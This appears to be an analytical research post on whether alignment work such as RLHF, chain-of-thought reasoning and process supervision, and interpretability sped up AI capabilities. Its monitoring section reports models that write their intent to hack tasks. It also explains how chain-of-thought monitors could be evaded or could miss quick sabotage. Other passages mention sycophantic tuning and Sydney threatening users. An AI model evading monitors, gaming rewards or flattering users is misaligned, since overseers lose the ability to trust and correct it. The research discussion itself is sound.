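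Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman too cared about safety. Habryka wanted to see a laboratory that had taken up RLHF without any influence from Christiano's circle, and he discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in a September 2022 paper, but Irving was one of the paper's senior authors.

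Habryka's point about timing seems strong. In the nearly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory without ties to the original group released a comparable product trained this way. Christiano was probably right that RLHF would have come eventually, given the earlier research on human comparisons and other groups' use of human feedback in translation and dialogue. But it could easily have arrived a year or two later than it did. Conjecture used this part of Christiano's essay as its example of the argument from inevitable rediscovery, which it considers dangerous.

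Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing for safety, if others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities, if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a different way, so its benefits and harms both depend on how much sooner. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it also means that if he discounts the harm because others would have developed RLHF anyway, he has to discount the benefit too.

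### Two imperfect comparisons

The participants looked for cases in which OpenAI or Microsoft had sold similar models with and without RLHF. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seemed to be one such case. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 had a real but modest advantage.

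The comparison has three problems. The supposedly supervised model, text-davinci-002, also learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests the reinforcement-learning step and not the value of human feedback. The outputs it learned from came from what Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, called "a mix of previously trained models". According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, some of those models may themselves have been trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 may have copied its effects. OpenAI may also have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways, for instance with better pretraining data.

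The first two problems probably make RLHF look less important than it was, while the third could make it look more important. Some indirect evidence also suggests that the difference was hard to see. For months, many people who closely studied text-davinci-002 assumed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF and attributed its odd behavior to that training. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* is a correction by a researcher who had discussed this behavior with dozens of people, none of whom pointed out the mistake.

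Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to users by its internal name, Sydney, seemed to support the other side. In February 2023 it threatened and insulted some early users. Habryka cited a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of OpenAI's RLHF process. If so, he argued, Sydney was what the next-best method produced, and no company could build a business on it.

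This depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system, and there are other explanations. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that well-made supervised models did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done the training badly. Sydney also read web pages, so users could steer it by planting text online. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Still, the case exposes a weakness in the davinci comparison. Tests on ordinary tasks measure how good a model usually is, but a company with a reputation to protect also cares about the worst thing its chatbot will say to someone trying to provoke it.

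The two comparisons are inconclusive, but together with the InstructGPT results they suggest that a chatbot without RLHF would have been possible in late 2022, though noticeably worse and riskier for a large company to release.

### From dollars to weeks

While trying to agree on a number with Christiano, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this total could easily vary by half depending on events, and that new products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT would then be 8% to 20% of the effect of all new products, which he found reasonable for the most successful one.

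Christiano had complained that if every important event got this much credit, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. He later pointed out that the squares of independent effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes of $10 billion each could account for that, because 100 × 10² = 100². Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept the figure. An extra $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion or 2% of $500 billion.

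He guessed that a rise of 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or less than one week if it lasted only a single year. He did not write out a formula, but a simple one comes close to his numbers:

weeks gained = 52 × s × e × T.

Here s is the proportional rise in investment, e is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% of extra investment, and T is the number of years before the money would have arrived anyway. If a shortage of talented people and good ideas limits e to 0.4, and T is two years, then a 2% rise gains 0.8 weeks and a 5% rise gains 2.1 weeks. If T is one year, the gains are half as large.

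Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole, including effects other than investment, sped up AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards general AI, where each dollar speeds up AGI three to five times as much as other AI spending. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. After news reports that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

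The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, s is 2% to 5%, e is 0.4 and T is two years.

| Assumption | Weeks gained |
|---|---|
| Close to Christiano's figures | 0.8 to 2.1 |
| Extra money is as productive as existing money (e = 1) | 2.1 to 5.2 |
| GPT-4 would have attracted the money about 3.5 months later (T = 0.3) | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| New money counts three to five times as much | 2.5 to 10.4 |
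| The same, with half the credit going to RLHF | 1.2 to 5.2 |
| $10 billion on top of a relevant total of only $50 billion (s = 20%) | 8.3 |

The last row comes from another commenter, who thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in 2023. The same $10 billion is a bigger share of this smaller total, so ChatGPT's estimated effect is larger. But using the smaller total and also multiplying by three to five would adjust twice for spending that has little to do with AGI.

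The length of the delay, T, matters most, and its value depends on the question. Christiano expected the gap between what language models could do and what the public believed to close by the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A few months is therefore a sensible value for T when asking whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT when it did. But OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4. Without it, GPT-4 might have reached the public as something more like Sydney, and the delay could have been much longer.

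A fair central estimate seems to be that ChatGPT sped up AI development by a few weeks, with RLHF responsible for perhaps half of that. The true figure could be several times higher if ChatGPT started a race that would otherwise have begun years later. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own work. Safety-minded researchers may have sped up development more by scaling up GPT-3, and Christiano thought that their role in training language models was a better argument against them than RLHF.

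### Preference training since ChatGPT

Most chatbot developers adopted some form of preference training after 2022, but they have changed the method. Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with those of an AI system that compares answers against written principles. In 2023, a Stanford team introduced direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It replaces the reward r in the comparison loss above with β log(π/π₀), so a developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that a simpler method could have achieved much of what RLHF did, although the Stanford team derived theirs from the RLHF objective and might not have found it otherwise.

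Preference training still had a large effect on products in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained to please them can become less honest.

Few frontier developers in 2026 are likely to be using the 2022 method unchanged. They combine preference training with written rules that the model learns to reason about, and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Preference training mostly shapes how a model behaves towards its users. It made language models into popular products, but it probably explains little of the difference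 in raw ability between the models of 2022 and 2026.

### Would the 2018 policy have caught it?

The 2017 paper came out the year before MIRI announced its policy, and none of its authors worked at MIRI. But one can still ask whether a rule like MIRI's, which allowed release only when it was expected to benefit safety, would have kept the paper private.

There was a good case for publishing RLHF research. According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would remain once it worked. Publishing could change their minds. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. Christiano also argued that researchers need working RLHF systems to produce realistic examples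 of models that mislead the people who rate them.

A cautious reviewer would have seen some of the danger too. The paper's conclusion described the work as a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning in complex real-world tasks. A method for making AI do what people want could obviously be commercially useful, without an indirect chain of influence like the one Soares feared from probability theory. But from backflips and Atari games, the reviewer would have had no obvious way to foresee a chatbot with 100 million users.

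Nielsen (2025) would probably have wanted the reviewer to be stricter. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, even if it never escapes their control, and that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On this view, the obedience that RLHF produces is part of the problem. Christiano thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He expects that people would then underestimate AI for longer and later face faster, more abrupt progress. Conjecture also lists this argument among those it considers dangerous, and it is a weak defence of any particular advance because it could justify almost all of them.

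Even a strict reviewer might have achieved little by keeping the paper secret. As with the scaling laws, OpenAI could still have used the method in its own products, and so could DeepMind, whose staff were co-authors. After ChatGPT appeared, secrecy might have slowed Google's other teams, Meta and smaller companies, but they would have known that such a product was possible and could have started from the older papers on human comparisons.

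## Step-by-step reasoning and process supervision

Since late 2024, the strongest language models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering hard problems. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. Alignment researchers had long wanted AI systems to reason in small, readable steps that people could check. If reasoning models grew out of that wish, alignment research may have sped up capabilities more through them than through RLHF.

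### Early experiments with written steps

Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved system to answer still harder questions. In a 2018 paper, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on five simple algorithmic tasks, with a program standing in for the person. Their networks did not write out reasoning in English.

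Other researchers worked on written steps without any alignment motive. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network to write explanations while it solved algebra problems. In July 2020, early users of GPT-3 found that a large language model could do something similar with no extra training, as Gwern recounts in *NN Inner Monologue*. Many of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game narrated by GPT-3. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication when they asked for the answer, but they could coax it into solving such problems by setting up a dialogue with a fictional character who worked through them step by step. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of these experiments, including anonymous posts on the message board 4chan.

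Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out the steps helps. In a five-step calculation, one mistake spoils the result, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get the whole calculation right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If writing out the steps raises the rate to 99% per step, the total rises to about 95%. The model can also use the text it has already written as a kind of memory.

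At least one user connected the trick to Christiano's proposal. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author got GPT-3 to add a list of numbers. One copy of GPT-3 picked out the first number and another kept the running total, while the author passed results between them. This method, which the author called amplification, was slow and needed some retries, but it shows that people familiar with alignment ideas were trying them on GPT-3 very early.

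### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, 16 months after the AI Dungeon experiments, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project to find out whether training a language model to write out its thoughts would make it easier to understand. MIRI offered to pay for text adventures that included the narrator's thoughts as well as the story.

In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout at breakfast. In the written thoughts, the narrator notes that a fire mage called Morven has found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the next passage, the roommate tells the player he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. MIRI planned to train a model to produce such thoughts and then use them to write the story. If this worked, a reader could use the thoughts to predict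 what would happen next, or edit them to change the plot.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures, and a further $1 million to anyone who could organise the writing of 100 more. Each adventure was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would take two months to write one.

This is a rare case in which outsiders can see how MIRI applied its secrecy policy to a specific idea. Soares, who wrote the announcement, thought the data could plausibly also improve capabilities, for instance by making stories more coherent. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, which it did in mid-2021. The work went too slowly, other people were publishing related results, and Soares expected any capability gains to be modest, so MIRI decided to continue in public. It also hoped the prizes would attract people who could run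 projects, which Soares and Yudkowsky saw as its main shortage.

The project made little progress. By January 2022, MIRI had accepted a partial adventure of 266 steps. By March 2023, it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes and halved the rate for new work to $10 a step. It closed the project in May 2024, and there is no public evidence that it trained a model on the adventures it bought.

The months of secrecy in 2021 probably protected nothing, because GPT-3 users had been openly discussing step-by-step prompting for a year. The secrecy may have delayed the work a little, but the public version also ran into difficulties, so secrecy was not the main problem.

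### Chain of thought reaches the laboratories

Within days of MIRI's announcement, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google published a paper on "scratchpads". They had trained language models to write down intermediate results when doing long addition or predicting a program's output. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, introduced the term "chain-of-thought prompting". They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and a sufficiently large model wrote out its own reasoning for new problems. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples were often unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

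In the discussion of Conjecture's essay warning against accelerating AI, participants disagreed about whether the 18 months between the first experiments and the chain-of-thought paper mattered. One defender of the essay argued that people around AI Dungeon kept the trick from spreading, which slowed progress until laboratories learned of it and began training models on written reasoning. A critic replied that anyone who wants a model to do mathematics will think of having it write out the steps. In the critic's view, the method became popular when models became good enough to use it, and the delay had almost no effect.

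The critic seems closer to the truth. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to write worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Gwern also reports that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and that it helped only models with more than about 80 billion parameters, which few laboratories had in 2020. Even so, the delay is a warning for anyone deciding what is safe to release because, as Andy Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* points out, GPT-3 turned out to be much more capable than people had thought when OpenAI released it.

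### Rewarding the steps or the answer

When models write out their reasoning, developers can reward each correct step, which is called process supervision, or only a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision. In one problem that OpenAI gave its human graders, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator.

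If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7). Here are three ways that a model might continue:

| Next steps | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | correct | every step correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | incorrect | error in the first of these steps |
| 5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14 | correct | error in the first of these steps |

In the second row, outcome supervision doesn't show where the mistake is. In the third, it rewards bad reasoning because two sign errors cancel out. Alignment researchers worried most about cases like the third, because a system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways people would reject.

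This concern has a history within alignment research. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit that had tested ideas related to iterated amplification, argued for supervising process rather than outcomes. That November, a DeepMind team that included Geoffrey Irving, who had helped develop RLHF for language models, compared the two methods on primary-school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) reported that they produced similar rates of wrong answers. Outcome feedback needed less labelling, but process feedback helped when the reasoning itself had to be sound.

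*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more data. Lightman's co-authors included Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. The team used a version of GPT-4 to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and paid people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To get more from each label, they mostly chose solutions that their current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

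They trained a process reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. Four steps at 98% and one at 30% give 0.98⁴ × 0.30, or about 28%, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were right.

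For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. The process model selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

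The two reward models in the main comparison learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human graders. Process supervision produced the better model at every amount of data. They suggested that DeepMind had found no difference in final answers because it had used fewer labels.

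They presented this as good news for alignment. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse and produces reasoning that is easier to follow. Safety methods often make a system less capable, which is known as an "alignment tax", but this one made the system more capable. They hoped this negative tax would encourage developers to adopt the method. The same gain in capabilities would have given a cautious reviewer good reason to hesitate over publishing the paper, but OpenAI published it along with all the labels.

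However, Lightman and colleagues trained graders but deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Reasoning models depend on that step.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought well. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for US high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the gain to reinforcement learning and to more computation when answering. OpenAI did not disclose whether it had rewarded individual steps. It reported that o1 reached 93% when a "learned scoring function" chose among 1,000 attempts. This function served the same purpose as the graders of 2023, but OpenAI did not describe how it worked.

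DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months later, and explained its method in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes starting from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and training it on problems whose answers a computer could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in marked places. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

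For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose that four were right and scored 1, while the other twelve scored 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then weights each answer by its distance from the average:

- right answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

These weights apply to the written reasoning as well as the final answer, so the steps that led to a right answer also become more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

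The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and some preference training for general conversation.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and given them up. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether one is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the errors of a neural-network grader, and retraining the grader takes more computation. DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested, but not worth the extra computation during large-scale training. It added that its failure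 did not prove that such models could never work.

### What reasoning models owe to alignment research

Alignment researchers had some of these ideas early. Christiano was thinking about splitting up hard questions before GPT-3 existed, and OpenAI gave an explicit alignment argument for process supervision. But the idea of having a language model write out its reasoning came from several places, including people playing a game. MIRI's version came about a year after the players'.

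There is no evidence that laboratories built on the Visible Thoughts Project. Google's scratchpad paper came out too soon after the project's announcement to have been a response, and Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's essay but nothing by MIRI. The evidence is stronger for process supervision, because some of the same people worked on it and on o1. Giambattista Parascandolo, whom Lightman and colleagues thank for help with their training data, is one of three key contributors to o1 who speak in OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI's credits for o1 also list Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe, as well as Jason Wei, who had moved there from Google. This shows that OpenAI's reasoning team drew on people from both lines of research, but not that o1 used rewards for individual steps.

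R1 is good evidence that reasoning models did not need process supervision, since DeepSeek tried the method and did better without it. A closer precursor to DeepSeek's approach is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in March 2022. They repeatedly trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping mainly the attempts that reached the right answer.

A capable base model seems to have mattered much more. In DeepSeek's early attempts, the same kind of training failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and started to work at 32 billion. It later worked on a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. That model came out before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning.

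R1 doesn't rule out the possibility that process supervision sped things up, because DeepSeek was following o1, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 had already shown competitors that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. The work on step-by-step grading may have helped OpenAI reach that result sooner by giving its staff experience with mathematical reasoning and a reason to invest in it. A gain of a few months seems plausible, but not a gain of years, because STaR was public and DeepSeek had published its training algorithm in early 2024, before o1. OpenAI's own secrecy gained it little time. It kept both its training method and o1's raw reasoning private, partly for competitive reasons, but had a rival with published weights by January 2025.

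Later research has not settled how useful step-level rewards are. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that these rewards help a model learn which steps mattered, but warns that a model can learn to exploit a grader's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary software instead of a learned grader to check each step, which works only where a step has a form that software can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for judging whether a whole solution is correct also gets better at judging its steps. If that result holds widely, developers may get much of the expected benefit of process supervision without paying anyone to label steps.

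### Monitoring what models write

Written reasoning also gave safety researchers a partial view of how a model reaches its decisions, which they had lacked. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues for using it. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheat on a task often write down their intention, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

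They give two reasons why this works. Models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text, and on hard problems they must. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as text. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

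Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this view into models' reasoning. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write it while doing something else. Process supervision is one way of giving such rewards. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had called it inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. By 2025, many safety researchers valued chains of thought because developers had mostly not trained them directly. OpenAI gave a similar reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users. The company wanted the model to be free to write whatever it was thinking, which ruled out training the reasoning to be presentable.

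Leaving the reasoning alone also carries a risk, because rewarding only answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this made the model slightly less capable. A company in a close race might skip such a reward to avoid that loss. New designs that let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words could remove the readable text altogether. Korbak and colleagues do not want developers to preserve readable reasoning in every case, because some forms of process supervision might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify making its reasoning harder to monitor. They recommend measuring how well monitors work on each new model and considering the results before release.

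Evidence from 2026 shows why such measurements are necessary. Weiyan Shi and co-authors found that models did nearly as well on benchmark mathematics questions when the researchers removed half the written reasoning. Shi cautioned that the text may not be connected to the final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of such reasoning as "far from settled". The team's result means that a harmless-looking chain of thought on an easy task is weak evidence about what the model is doing. It does not refute the argument from hard problems, since a model may not need to write much for a question it finds easy.

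Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that frontier models could solve three-minute problems about half the time with no chain of thought, according to Gwern's updated *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. If so, monitors that read the chain of thought should still be able to catch plans that take much longer to work out, such as complicated sabotage. They could miss a bad decision that takes only a moment's thought, and the range of such decisions will grow if models get better at reasoning without text.

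## Interpretability research and new model architectures

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model rather than its written reasoning. They hope to find and prevent dangerous behaviour, but the same knowledge could help engineers design better networks. This has happened at least once. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism inside transformers, and nine months later a university team cited their work when it designed an alternative to the transformer. Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download, use layers based partly on that alternative.

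### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which match queries with keys independently of one another. Some of them learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text. If the token B came after A before, and A appears again, these heads make B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which such heads continue with "sat on the mat". Treating each word as one token, the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

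1. An earlier head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries a record of "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches these records for "cat", finds the one attached to "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

This works even on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the network is applying a rule and not recalling a phrase.

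Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its input. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared in a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

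The researchers did this work for safety reasons. They wanted to reverse-engineer models to anticipate problems, and they thought a mesa-optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had described might operate through learning from the input.

Because Anthropic published the work, outsiders could add to the evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing the induction heads from three larger models that were learning artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues calculated that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer grows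 with the square of the input length.

### What the alternatives to attention lacked

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far. At each token u, a layer updates its summary x and computes an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ, yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ.

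The computation these models need grows only roughly in proportion to the length of the text. By 2022 they did well on audio but predicted text worse than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. Citing Olsson and colleagues, they wrote that these had been "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers". In the induction-head task, a special token appears twice and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and should answer "2".

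The older state space models did badly on these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not store what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the text, and they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the last few tokens by shifting them along a list, and another stores information for the rest of the text. H3 makes comparisons by multiplying signals together. In the example, the layer stores "2" because the token before it was "a", and outputs it when "a" appears again. The shifting part does much the same job as the earlier of the two heads in a transformer.

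The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
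| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid version with two attention layers beat it. With 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

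Interpretability's influence is explicit in this case, but two results in the table are reasons not to overstate it. Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing on the induction-head task, yet it predicted web text better than S4D, which did much better on the task. And once each design had two attention layers, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, because those layers supplied most of the ability that the recall tasks had shown to be missing.

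Fu and colleagues could also have found the problem without Anthropic. They trace associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, which predates the transformer, and say that linear attention, an older idea, loosely inspired H3. Anthropic's paper gave them a second task and a good reason to believe that recall mattered for language.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues extended H3 two months later in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer networks. They also made the tasks harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary. Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its main operation ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention. These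 were impressive results for small research models in early 2023, but Hyena's own design did not become the standard.

### From Mamba to the models of 2026

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) found a more general weakness in the older state space models. A, B and C are the same for every token, so the layer can't store a name and ignore a comma. In Mamba, B, C and a setting that controls how fast the summary changes all depend on the current token. Gu and Dao wrote that they built on intuition from "important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads", and they based Mamba's block partly on H3's. With 3 billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

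The Mamba paper acknowledges less influence from interpretability. LSTMs had long used input-dependent gates to control what they keep, a connection Gu and Dao discuss. They also call their change "quite natural" and mention earlier attempts at special cases. The main obstacle had been speed, since a layer whose rules change with each token can't use the usual shortcut for fast training. They overcame this with an algorithm that uses a chip's memory carefully, and the algorithm did not draw on work on induction heads. Gu had worked on state space models before Anthropic's paper, so something like Mamba would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps some months later.

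Researchers kept using recall tests. *Zoology* (2023), on measuring and improving recall in efficient language models, thanks Fu and Dao for their advice. *Geometric SSM* (2025) introduces a harder version of the induction-head task in which the cue is several tokens long. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) presents the Gated DeltaNet design as an improvement on Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, and reports better recall. On one test of finding a fact hidden in a long text, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, compared with 56.2% for Mamba-2.

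Gated DeltaNet stores links between keys k and values v in a table of numbers S. For each new token it does the following:

- It fades the old contents by multiplying S by α, a number between 0 and 1.
- It looks up the value now stored under k, which is Sᵀk.
- It adds βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ to S, where β sets how strongly to correct the error.

If the table already returns the right value, the error is zero and nothing needs to be written. This "delta rule" is far older than interpretability research. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) traces the correction strength β to 1960 work by Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff and to a 2021 paper by Imanol Schlag and colleagues. Each delta-rule update is a small step towards solving the least-squares problem that the mesa-layer solves in full.

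Several open-weight models now use layers of this kind:

- **Nemotron 3**, from Nvidia, is the most direct descendant. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that mostly use Mamba-2 layers in place of attention, because these layers need only a constant amount of memory during generation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters.
- **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next**, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers.
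- **Kimi K3**, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a version of Gated DeltaNet in which different rows of the table can fade at different rates. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers use KDA, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all of them.

Kimi K3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) points out that other leading open models, such as GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3, keep attention and save computation by applying it to selected parts of the text. So the new layers are useful but not necessary for a strong model.

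### How much of this came from interpretability?

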